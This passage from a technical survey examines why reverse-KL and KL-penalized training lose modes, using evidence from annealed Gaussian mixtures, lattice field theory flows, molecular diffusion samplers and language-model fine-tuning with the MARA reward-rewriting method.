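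With R = 3, target weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 512 dimensions, training at T = 1 sent both means to the same peak. The simpler approach of starting with components wide enough to cover both peaks did not help, because their widths quickly shrank to 1 and the means still converged on one peak. Holding the components at their large initial width also led to collapse. Training with annealing found both peaks, so covering both peaks at the start is not a substitute for a high-temperature target.

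Their schedule lowers the temperature by a constant percentage per unit of time, from T₀ to 1 over a time t₀:

T(t) = T₀^(1 − t/t₀).

The cooling rate is κ = log(T₀)/t₀. When κ is below 1, the variance of the policy's components follows the temperature with a short delay. Training then moves from a first phase to a second at a temperature of about R².

While T is well above R², the components are so wide that they overlap almost completely. The target's pull is weak, and the entropy term dominates and quickly drives the two means to opposite sides of the origin. At first they lie along a random direction, nearly perpendicular to the target's axis. But any slight difference in their alignment with that axis grows exponentially, so each mean leans toward a different peak. The growth rate is proportional to R/√T, so it is fastest just above the transition and very slow at very high temperatures.

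Once T is well below R², each mean moves independently to the peak on its side of the dividing line. That line lies a distance

ε = log(w*/(1 − w*)) / (2R²)

from the midpoint, on the lighter peak's side. Training avoids collapse if the hot phase has pushed the means far enough apart to fall on either side of it. Fogliani and colleagues treat the change between phases as sudden and obtain a formula for the chance of failure, which simplifies to

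P(collapse) = erf(ε√d · e^(−I)), with I = √(2/π) × (√(1 − κ)/κ) × (√α − R/√T₀).

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. The quantity I measures how much the hot phase separates the means, and α is a constant that sets the exact transition temperature. An α of about 0.85 matched the experiments. For the target used, the formula gives the following chances of collapse, where one unit of time is 20 training steps:

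| Starting temperature T₀ | Cooling steps | κ | Predicted chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no annealing) | none | none | 99% |
| 12 | 500 | 0.10 | 89% |
| 90 | 250 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 90 | 500 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 6% |

Annealing can therefore fail in two ways. If T₀ is close to R², which is 9 here, the hot phase ends before the means have separated. If T₀ is much higher but cooling takes no longer, most of the cooling time goes to temperatures where the means separate slowly, and too little is left for the useful range. Someone who does not know R should raise T₀ and the cooling time together, so that κ does not increase. Fogliani and colleagues checked the formula against 100 random starts for each schedule. It agreed very well when T₀ was high and less well as T₀ approached R².

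The formula assumes many dimensions, policy means at the correct distance from the origin, and policy weights fixed at one half each. The last assumption matters because the target's weights in the main experiment are 0.8 and 0.2. A policy that covers both peaks equally has a missing mass of 0.3 and a reverse KL of ½ log(0.5/0.8) + ½ log(0.5/0.2), or 0.22. A policy with both components on the large peak has a reverse KL of −log 0.8, which is also 0.22. The two solutions are therefore equally good under the objective in this experiment, and annealing succeeds by steering training to the one that covers both peaks.

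Additional experiments relax some of these assumptions. When Fogliani and colleagues let training adjust the weights, they found the same trade-off between starting temperature and cooling time, but with a sharper boundary between success and failure. Runs that started very hot and cooled quickly failed mostly because a weight vanished. The trade-off also appeared in normalizing flows in 128 dimensions, over 200 runs per schedule, and in flows trained on a target with five peaks, one holding half the probability and the others an eighth each.

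All of these targets have peaks of equal width, which makes annealing easier. Raising the temperature from 1 to T multiplies a round Gaussian peak's share of the probability by a factor proportional to its width to the power d(1 − 1/T). In 100 dimensions at T = 2, a peak twice as wide as another gains a factor of 2^50 (about 10^15) relative to it. At that temperature, the target would put almost no probability on the narrower peak, so even a policy that matched the target perfectly would have to discover that peak during cooling.

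## Evidence from physics samplers

Physics gives the cleanest test of whether training drops modes. The energy is an exact formula, so a faulty score can't explain what a sampler leaves out. For small systems, long conventional simulations also show what the sampler should have produced. Symmetry can partly determine the correct distribution without a simulation, since mirror-image modes like the magnet's must be equally probable.

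### A lattice field with a known answer

Nicoli and colleagues ran their tests on φ⁴ theory, a simple model from lattice field theory, which studies physical fields on a grid of points. Each point x carries a real number φ(x) instead of the magnet's +1 or −1. The energy, which physicists call the action in this setting, is

S = Σ [−2κ φ(x)(φ(right) + φ(up)) + (1 − 2λ)φ(x)² + λφ(x)⁴], summed over all points x,

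where φ(right) and φ(up) are the values at the next points in the two grid directions. The first term lowers the energy when neighboring values have the same sign, and the last one stops the values from growing without limit. Nicoli and colleagues fixed λ at 0.022 and varied κ, the hopping parameter. Raising κ acts much like cooling the magnet. Above about 0.275, the histogram of the average field splits into a positive and a negative peak, and configurations between the peaks become rarer as κ rises further.

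They trained normalizing flows on a 16×8 and a 64×8 grid in three ways:

- by reverse KL, with an ordinary network;
- by reverse KL, with a network that always gives φ and −φ the same probability;
- by forward KL, on 50 million configurations from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard simulation method.

All three kinds trained for 700,000 steps in batches of about 8,000. The reverse-KL flows therefore learned from some 5.6 billion of their own samples, and the forward-KL flow went through its examples more than a hundred times. The amount of training can't explain the differences at κ = 0.5:

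| Flow | 16×8 grid | 64×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, ordinary network | Keeps one of the two modes | Misses most of the target |
| Reverse KL, symmetry built in | Covers both modes | Misses most of the target |
| Forward KL | Matches the simulation | Matches the simulation |

On the small grid, the ordinary flow lost the negative mode, and building in the symmetry prevented this, because a symmetric flow can't drop one mode and keep its mirror image. On the large grid, the symmetric flow worked at κ = 0.2 and 0.3 but began to fail at 0.4, where the peaks are further apart. Symmetry fixes how much probability each mode gets, but the network still has to learn what the configurations inside a mode look like, which is harder with 512 points than with 128.

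*Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* (2026) trained a flow by reverse KL on a 20×20 grid. The flow reached an effective sample size of 90% while producing only one of the two modes, a failure the paper found was due entirely to a missing symmetry. Adding a layer that acts on the average field, and training it first with the rest of the network frozen, produced both modes in balance. They stayed balanced when full training resumed. The objective still did not strongly favor either solution, but the flow now started from samples in both modes.

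### Two estimates of the free energy

A histogram of the average field shows the loss only because physicists already know to check that quantity. Nicoli and colleagues also measured the loss through the free energy, F = −T log Z, which they estimated in two ways. The q-estimator averages the importance weight, exp(−S)/q, over samples from the flow to estimate Z. The p-estimator averages the inverse ratio, q/exp(−S), over samples from the target to estimate 1/Z.

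Both are correct with unlimited samples. With finite samples, each average includes only the configurations that were drawn, and the resulting errors have opposite signs.

- Averaging exp(−S)/q over the flow's samples cancels q and leaves the sum of exp(−S) over the region that the flow reaches. This sum can't exceed Z, so the q-estimator gives a free energy that is correct or too high.
- Averaging q/exp(−S) over the target's samples cancels exp(−S) and leaves 1/Z times the flow's probability in the region that those samples reach. This probability can't exceed one, so the estimate of Z is correct or too high and the free energy is correct or too low.

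Apart from sampling noise, the true value therefore lies between the two estimates. The two-atom magnet, whose true free energy is −1.36, shows both errors. If a batch from Policy A contains no "both down" sample, the q-estimator gives −1.02. Policy B puts half of its probability on mixed configurations, which are rare under the target. A batch of 50 target samples has about a 40% chance of containing no mixed configurations, and the p-estimator then gives −1.69.

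Nicoli and colleagues calculated an independent reference value by adding up small free-energy differences from separate simulations at κ = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. Both estimates from the forward-KL flow agreed with this value. For the ordinary reverse-KL flow, the q-estimator was too high on both grids. On the large grid, the p-estimator was also far too low, so the reverse-KL flows were missing configurations that the target does contain and also producing ones that it rarely contains.

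Dividing the q-estimate of Z by the p-estimate gives a coverage estimate, w. It is close to 1 for a good flow, and 1 − w estimates the missing mass. With Policy A's faulty batch, w is 7.7/15.05, or 0.51, so the estimated missing mass is 0.49, the target's probability of "both down". On the 16×8 grid, the ordinary reverse-KL flow's w was around 0.5 for every κ from 0.4 to 0.7, as expected after losing one of two equal modes. On the 64×8 grid, w fell toward zero.

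The value near zero is harder to interpret, because w also drops when the p-estimator is wrong. Policy B reaches every state of the two-atom magnet, but the faulty batch of target samples would also give it a w of 0.51. On the large grid, both estimators were off. The low w there shows that the flow's typical configurations barely overlap with the target's, which Nicoli and colleagues acknowledge is not what people usually mean by mode collapse. Conversely, w does not detect weight misallocation. Xu proves that the average importance weight equals Z for any policy that reaches every region, however wrong the proportions.

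### Which samplers collapsed, and in how many dimensions

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 sampling methods on the same set of targets, including a mixture of 40 Gaussians in 2, 50 and 200 dimensions. It scored how evenly each method's samples spread over the modes, from 0 if all samples fall in one mode to 1 if every mode gets an equal share.

In two dimensions, every method except a single Gaussian reached all the modes. In 50 and 200 dimensions, only the diffusion samplers avoided collapse. A diffusion sampler turns random noise into a sample over many small random steps (128 in this comparison), with a neural network guiding each step.

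Minimizing a reverse KL appears to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a sampler to lose modes. Sequential Monte Carlo collapsed in high dimensions, although it has no network and minimizes no reverse KL. It moves a population of samples through a series of distributions that gradually turn into the target, copying samples with high weights and deleting those with low ones. Blessing and colleagues traced the collapse to this copying and deleting. Leaving the step out reduced the collapse but gave a worse evidence lower bound (ELBO). Some of the diffusion samplers that kept their modes do minimize a reverse KL, computed over the whole path from noise to sample.

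Covering more modes did not make the samples good. One target was a distribution that a neural network had learned from small pictures of clothing. It had 784 dimensions and ten modes, one for each class of garment. The diffusion samplers scored 0.61 to 0.62 for mode coverage, while the single Gaussian scored 0. But the single Gaussian had a better ELBO, at −58 compared with −2,199 for the best diffusion sampler. Blessing and colleagues observed that every method on this target either collapsed or produced poor samples.

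Diffusion samplers did worse in later tests. Noble, Grenioux and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Reference-based Diffusion Sampling for Multi-modal Distributions*, used a target with two modes, holding 2/3 and 1/3 of the probability, and measured each sampler's error in the weight of the larger mode. Two diffusion samplers from the earlier comparison, the path integral sampler (PIS) and the denoising diffusion sampler (DDS), were off by 6 and 12 percentage points in 16 dimensions. In 64 dimensions both were off by 33 points, the error a sampler would make by putting all its samples on the larger mode. A third, the time-reversed diffusion sampler (DIS), was off by about 16.5 points in every dimension they tried. It covered both modes but split its samples evenly between them instead of two to one.

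Noble and colleagues had trained these samplers with a different loss, meant to explore modes better than reverse KL, so changing the objective was not enough. Their own method was off by only 4 points in 64 dimensions. It also stayed close to the right answer on a φ⁴ model with 32 sites in a line, where all of its competitors collapsed. However, it needs the locations of the modes in advance. It starts a conventional simulation in each mode, fits a mixture of Gaussians to the results and trains the diffusion sampler starting from that mixture.

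*A Trust Region Approach for Learning Schrödinger Bridges* (Koshizuka, Zimmer and colleagues, including Blessing, 2026) also reports collapse in PIS and DIS. The target was a mixture of ten Gaussians with unequal weights. If each Gaussian is counted as a region, both samplers had a missing mass of at least 0.70 in every test from 10 to 100 dimensions.

The width of the starting noise may account for part of the disagreement. Blessing and colleagues matched it to the target's range wherever they knew that range, and found that a narrow start can limit a sampler to a few modes. Noble and colleagues found that PIS and DDS depend heavily on this width, and that the best value is hard to find without samples from the target. The samplers in the 2024 comparison may therefore have resisted collapse partly because of information that a user with a new problem would lack.

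### Rare shapes of a small molecule

Molecules are a harder test than lattices because their modes have very unequal weights and no symmetry connects them. The usual benchmark is alanine dipeptide, whose shape depends mainly on two backbone rotation angles, phi and psi. One of its stable shapes, C7ax, has only about 0.17% of the probability.

Koshizuka and colleagues trained two diffusion samplers on this molecule. The first, the Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler (ASBS), learns from its own samples and the slope of the energy at each one. The slope shows which way a peak lies, but not how much probability distant peaks hold relative to each other. The second, their own, adds this information by using importance weights during training. It also limits how far each update can move the policy, since large updates make the weights unreliable. They spread some of the starting samples along phi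 to give both samplers a chance of finding C7ax.

ASBS found C7ax, and at first produced it about 50 times too often. Its share then fell to a fifth of the correct value, and training broke down shortly afterwards. Limiting the size of some training signals prevented the breakdown, but the share of C7ax kept shrinking to 0.0001% of the output, or about 10 samples in 10 million. The other sampler kept its share of C7ax near the reference throughout training.

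| Sampler | Training epochs | C7ax share | Error in phi (KL) | Error in psi (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASBS, before breakdown | 54,000 | 0.034% | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| ASBS, after breakdown | 58,500 | 0.193% | 0.297 | 0.379 |
| ASBS, limited signals | 70,000 | 0.0001% | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| Limited updates with importance weights | 120,000 | 0.272% | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Correct value | | about 0.17% | 0 | 0 |

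The overall error in phi, the angle that separates C7ax from the common shapes, was lower in the version of ASBS that had lost C7ax (0.025) than in the one that still produced some (0.046). C7ax holds too little probability to affect this error much. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Sampling with Molecular Collective Variables* (2025) notes that, for molecules in general, a sampler can do well on standard measures by concentrating on the most populated regions. The share of C7ax can also mislead. In the second row of the table, ASBS after the breakdown had nearly the right share, but 19% of its samples were mirror images of the real molecule.

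Losing C7ax completely adds only 0.0017 to the missing mass, so most averages over the molecule's shapes would hardly change. But the free-energy difference between two shapes depends on the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A share 1,700 times too small gives an error in this difference of about 7.4 times the thermal energy (ln 1,700 ≈ 7.4). The share of 0.272%, which is 1.6 times too large, gives an error of about 0.5 times the thermal energy.

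The loss of C7ax in ASBS is evidence about training on a policy's own samples more broadly, because ASBS does not minimize an ordinary reverse KL. Boltzmann generators, which are molecular samplers built on normalizing flows, provide evidence on reverse KL itself. *Temperature-Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2025) reports that a flow that has collapsed onto one mode generally does not escape if the other modes are too far away. To address this, its method trains the flow with reverse KL at 1,200 K and then anneals it to 300 K.

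The right starting temperature varies by molecule. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) used the same procedure as a baseline. Starting at 1,200 K was adequate for alanine dipeptide and the larger alanine tetrapeptide, but reverse-KL training on the ELIL tetrapeptide had already collapsed at that temperature, so the cooling had to start at 3,000 K.

Training that improves a policy gradually also depends on what the policy initially produces. The sampler in *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) missed a few very improbable shapes of alanine dipeptide. The same shapes were missing from its initial samples, and according to the paper, training may not recover modes absent at the start.

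Forward KL has a similar weakness when the trainer has no reference simulation. In *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulation with approximate target samples. They made these by reweighting the flow's own output and moving each sample slightly according to the energy function. Forward-KL training on these samples missed modes on two test targets, but they recovered all the missing modes when they added a separate search for low-energy regions to the training.

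### What carries over to other policies

The samplers that kept their modes in these experiments nearly always used information from outside the energy function. Nicoli and colleagues had 50 million simulated configurations, Noble and colleagues knew the locations of the modes, and Koshizuka and colleagues knew which angle to spread their starting samples along. Someone fitting a policy to an unfamiliar target may have no such information, so the failures probably carry over to other fields more readily than the remedies do.

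Exact symmetries are especially hard to replace, and they are useful well beyond φ⁴ theory. *Machine learning for lattice QCD* (2026), a review of samplers for the theory of quarks and gluons, reports that building the theory's symmetries into the flow helps. A language model has no similar symmetries to use, because no general rule turns one good story into a different, equally good one.

Language-model training has a partial substitute for reference samples when the reward is a pass/fail check. Drawing answers from the reference model and discarding those that fail gives exact samples from the filtered model. Each valid sample takes about eight attempts if 12% of answers pass, and about a million if one in a million does. This method therefore takes the most attempts on the hardest problems, where a trainer has the most to gain from reinforcement learning.

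Another difference is that a physics sampler usually begins with noise and has to discover every mode, whereas a language model begins fine-tuning with a wide range of behaviors from its earlier training. Failures to find a mode, like those on the φ⁴ grids, may therefore overstate the risk for language models. The disappearance of C7ax is a closer parallel, because ASBS was producing that shape far too often before training almost eliminated it.

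## When the fine-tuning target itself excludes good answers

The physics samplers missed modes that their targets contained. In language model fine-tuning, the target itself can exclude good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common choices of reward, reference model and β produce such targets, and that these choices affect diversity more than the direction of the KL divergence does.

### The target that a KL penalty creates

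Fine-tuning with a KL penalty maximizes

J(π) = average over π of R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where R(y) is the reward for output y and π_ref is the reference model. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce the highest-scoring output every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this distribution collapse, and points out that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to it.

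With the penalty, training is equivalent to minimizing a reverse KL, as Dymetman proves. To see why, we can write the penalty as an average and take −β outside:

J(π) = −β × average over π of [log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − R(y)/β].

The last two terms are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). Dividing that product by its total, Z, gives the target:

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then J(π) = −β KL(π‖G) + β log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, so J is highest when π equals G. β acts as a temperature, so a smaller β concentrates G more on the responses with the highest reward.

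Z cancels when we compare two outputs:

log [G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β.

A trainer can therefore calculate the target odds of any two answers before training, using their rewards and reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues base most of their argument on this formula.

### Small gaps in reward

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their odds under the fine-tuning target are exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. For a gap of 0.1, the higher-reward answer is 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1 and 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds are e^100, or about 10^43 to 1.

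At β = 0.001, two answers stay within ten-to-one odds of each other only if their rewards differ by no more than 0.0023. A reward model, which is a network trained to score open-ended answers, is unlikely to be that precise. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised the average score from 10.9 to about 15. A gap of 0.1 between two stories would mean little on that scale, but the target would almost entirely exclude the lower-scoring one.

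The KL penalty prevents the complete concentration that maximizing reward alone would produce, but a small β still allows heavy concentration. At β = 0.01, if two images are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the fine-tuning target favors the higher-reward image by 22,000 to 1. Researchers still often describe the penalty as protection against collapse. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), for example, credits it with mitigating mode collapse in image models, and uses a β of 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them.

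An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, has the same weakness. With a bonus of strength η and no KL penalty, the target is proportional to exp(R(y)/η), so small differences in reward again produce very large odds. This target also ignores the reference model, so gibberish and a fluent answer are equally likely if neither earns any reward.

### Equal rewards keep the reference model's odds

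Automatic checks for mathematics and code usually give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0. The reward term in the log-odds formula is then zero for any two correct answers, so the target keeps the reference model's odds between them whatever β is.

A decomposition in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why β drops out. If z is the policy's pass rate and q the reference model's, then

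KL(π‖π_ref) is the sum of three terms. The first is the KL between the pass rates, z for π and q for π_ref. The second is the KL between the two models' conditional distributions over correct answers, weighted by z. The third is the KL between their conditional distributions over wrong answers, weighted by 1 − z.

The reward depends only on z, so at any pass rate the policy can make the last two terms zero without reducing the reward. It does this by matching the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones.

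Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method in 9% of its attempts, by a rare method in 0.1%, and fails otherwise. With a small β, the target gives the common method a probability of 98.9% and the rare one 1.1%. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a target multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. Yet the rare method is eleven times as likely as before fine-tuning, and the target matches the filtered model almost exactly, so its missing mass relative to that model is close to zero. The 90-to-1 imbalance comes from the reference model, and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged.

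GX-Chen and colleagues present both cases as reasons why the target concentrates on one region, but unequal rewards are more damaging because only they can remove a correct answer that the reference model gave often.

### When the better answer is the rarer one

If the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, the two terms of the formula pull in opposite directions. They balance at

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in reference log-probability).

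GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on one of their toy policies. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05. The other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95, which made it about seven times rarer. The formula predicts that, as β decreases, the target will switch from favoring the first output to favoring the second at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the experiment, the trained policy favored the first at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

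The next table works out the target for these two outputs, on the simplifying assumption that everything else earns no reward.

| β | Reward 0.75, more common | Reward 1.0, rarer | All zero-reward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| 0.15 | 46% | 36% | 17% |
| 0.13 | 46% | 46% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 11 billion | nearly 100% | practically none |

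Only a narrow range of β gives both good outputs substantial probability without also letting in many worthless ones. That range depends on the pair, so no single β will suit thousands of good answers that differ in reward and reference probability.

A β that is too large can instead keep a better action rare because the reference policy rarely takes it. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with two actions that the reference policy takes 98% and 2% of the time. The rare action is better by 0.6, but the best policy under the KL penalty takes it only 6.3% of the time, which implies a β of about 0.5. Lowering β to about 0.15 would make the two actions equally likely.

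### A forward-KL penalty is not forward-KL fitting

Because forward KL has a reputation for covering every mode, some trainers use it in the penalty:

J_fwd(π) = average over π of R(y) − β KL(π_ref‖π).

GX-Chen and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, may have estimated the forward divergence when its designers meant to use the reverse divergence.

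Changing the penalty does not turn training into a forward-KL fit. The penalty is now an average over the reference model's outputs, but the reward is still an average over the policy's own. Fitting G by forward KL would require samples from G for the policy to imitate. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of J_fwd is not the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target. Methods that collect high-reward answers and train the model to imitate them come closer to a forward-KL fit.

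The forward penalty has an optimum of its own. At that optimum, R(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y) must take the same value, Λ, for every output. Solving for the policy gives

G_fwd(y) = βπ_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ lies just above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds here too.

When rewards are unequal, the forward penalty can favor the better output either more or less strongly than the reverse penalty does. For the two outputs in the table, at β = 0.25, the forward penalty gives 74% to the better output and 1.7% to the more common one, a much more lopsided split than under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.01, it gives the more common output 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400, while the reverse penalty gives it 1 in 11 billion. Neither target has two substantial modes at that β, but in 10,000 samples a user would see the more common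 output several times under the forward penalty and almost certainly never under the reverse one.

The direction of the penalty therefore matters for support loss, even if it does not decide whether the target is balanced. The first preprint from GX-Chen and colleagues attributed mode coverage primarily to factors other than the type of KL. The published paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), makes the more careful claim that the regularizer determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the divergence even more importance in *The Choice of Divergence*, calling the choice a neglected key to preventing diversity collapse.

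Symmetric penalties don't solve the problem either. In the two-action example, replacing KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions alike, raises the better action's share from 6.3% to 90.5%. That helps if the other action is bad, but it reduces diversity if both are acceptable. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) compared how well different penalties maintain a balance between solution strategies. It found the forward-KL penalty vulnerable to excessive rewards and the Jensen–Shannon penalty extremely vulnerable.

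### The full-support guarantee

A theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. Juneja et al. train a generator to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and a second model to catch them. The generator could settle on one successful trick, so they add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to prevent this.

Their proof assumes that the reference model gives every output a positive probability. G(y) is then a positive number times an exponential, which is also positive, divided by a finite total, so every output has a positive probability under the target. From this they conclude that the generator cannot collapse to a "deterministic or low-support distribution".

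The theorem is correct, and it does separate a penalized objective from reward maximization alone, whose optimum can be a single output. We can also make it quantitative. Z is at most exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest reward, so

G(y) ≥ π_ref(y) × exp(−(R_max − R(y))/β).

The target can thus make an answer less likely than it is under the reference model only if some other answer has a higher reward.

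For every other answer, the guarantee can be too weak to matter. If two equally likely answers have a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the target gives the lower-scoring one a probability of about 4 × 10^−44. A computer that had drawn a billion samples per second since the Big Bang would have less than one chance in ten quadrillion of having produced it. The answer is still mathematically in the support, but a policy that matched this target would have lost it by the relative threshold that Nicoli and colleagues use, with any practical ε.

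Juneja and colleagues remark that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward actions as the penalty shrinks to zero. Their corollary rules out probabilities of exactly zero, but a language model's softmax already does that with or without a penalty, so the corollary does not prevent a loss of good answers that a user would notice.

### Rewriting the reward to level the target

If the target is the problem, a trainer can change it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards until all good answers have equal probability under G. The trainer first picks a threshold above which an answer counts as good. In each batch, the good answer with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

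R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Rewards below the threshold stay as they are. Putting the new reward into the formula for G cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer gets the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β).

In Dymetman's example with five outputs, the three valid ones have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The second is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1. At β = 0.1, the first output's reward rises to 1.079 and the third's to 1.020. These increases change the target's split among valid outputs from 20%, 44% and 36% to a third each.

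MARA needs no separate model to judge whether two answers differ, but its equal split has drawbacks of its own:

- It departs from the filtered model. In the five-output example, a policy that matched the MARA target perfectly would have a missing mass of 0.13 against the filtered model. That is a fault only if the user wants each valid answer at its natural rate.
- It levels the probability of individual texts, whereas users care about distinct answers. If one solution has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first gets a hundred times the total probability.
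- Among answers above the threshold, the reference model no longer favors natural text over strange text. A bizarre answer that fools the reward model gets as much weight as a good one.

MARA also can't reward an answer that the language model never samples during training, and the answers that need the largest bonus are the ones the model samples least when fine-tuning begins.

### Creative answers and molecules

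GX-Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on a subset of real user conversations, using rewards from another model. They then sampled ten responses to each of a set of open-ended prompts and counted how many were meaningfully different. RLOO in the table is another reinforcement learning algorithm, and MARA changed the rewards in such an algorithm.

| Training | Reward used in training | Reward from a separate model | Semantic diversity | Distinct responses out of 10 |
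|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.4 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.3 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

The reverse-KL version of MARA matched RLOO on distinct responses, within the margin of error. The forward-KL version produced about 0.7 more than RLOO, but the comparison has no forward-KL run without MARA, so the gain could come from MARA, the forward-KL penalty or both. Ordinary training had only slightly reduced the number of distinct responses, from 4.01 to 3.88 or 3.96, so MARA had little to restore. Semantic diversity, the average distance between responses in a numerical representation of their meaning, fell by 12% to 15% in every trained model, and MARA did not restore it.

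The molecule experiments used chemical language models, which write molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined how well a molecule was predicted to bind to a target protein, how much it resembled known drugs, and whether a chemist could make it. Each method could evaluate the reward 10,000 times. On the first of two tasks, the standard algorithm, REINVENT, found 6,569 different molecules with a reward of at least 0.80, and MARA found 6,834. On the second, which allowed only one common type of chemical reaction, REINVENT found 5,433 and MARA found 5,635.

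These gains of about 4% are in the number of molecules, not the variety of their structures. A measure that counts only molecules sufficiently unlike each other fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose from 35 to 36 on the second. The advantage also depended on a setting that controls how strongly the reward counts. When GX-Chen and colleagues doubled it, MARA found fewer molecules than REINVENT on the second task, 5,353 against 5,544. MARA made the search for good molecules slightly more efficient at some settings, which is useful in drug discovery but is little evidence that it recovers lost modes.

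### When training collapses further than the target

MARA had its clearest success on the simplest task. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model, to pick 1 or 2 at random with equal probability. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several values of β and several random seeds. Most runs learned the format almost perfectly. With the ordinary reward, all but one ended up giving only one answer, usually 1. With MARA, many runs produced 1s and 2s in nearly equal numbers.

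GX-Chen and colleagues note that 1 is the likelier answer under the base model, which fits their account of why most runs settled on it. But the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s among valid answers. If 80% of the base model's valid answers are 1s, the same should be true of a perfectly trained policy, at any β. The target can explain a policy that gives only 1s only if the base model produces hardly any 2s. The chance of seeing no 2s in 500 valid answers is at least 50% only if 2s make up no more than about 0.14% of valid answers.

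GX-Chen and colleagues do not report how often the base model produced 1s and 2s, but their results suggest that the fine-tuned models collapsed further than the target required. Most of the collapsed runs gave only 1s, but the others gave only 2s. When 1 is likelier under the reference model, no value of β makes 2 likelier under the target, so the runs that gave only 2s cannot have reached the optimum. Those runs would also have been very improbable if the base model almost never produced a 2.

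The objective did little to prevent this. With a base split of 80 to 20, giving only 1s adds log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.001, the resulting penalty is 0.0002 in reward, the same as for getting the format wrong once in about 4,500 answers.

When two answers earn the same reward, the gradient can still favor the more common one. Suppose a model answers 1 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives an invalid answer, with one adjustable softmax parameter for each. If valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.5. The gradient on each parameter is the answer's probability times its reward above the average, which is 0.20 for 1 and 0.05 for 2, so the parameter for 1 rises four times as fast. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for strategies in general, finding that without a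 KL penalty the policy collapses to the valid strategies with the largest initial probability. In a real run, chance can put 2 ahead early on, and the gradient would then favor 2.

Two other papers also propose causes besides the size of β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that weak regularization doesn't fully explain the collapse, which it attributes to the way outcome probabilities move apart when training maximizes average reward. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that accumulated variance degrades the target itself over long training, regardless of the algorithm.

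The target also seems to matter in the "1 or 2" task. MARA changes only the rewards, by amounts proportional to β, yet many of its runs kept both answers. If random drift alone had determined the outcome, such a small change should have made little difference. Sampling a few thousand answers from the untrained model with the same prompt would show how much of the collapse the target can explain.

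## Why pass/fail rewards concentrate on a few correct answers

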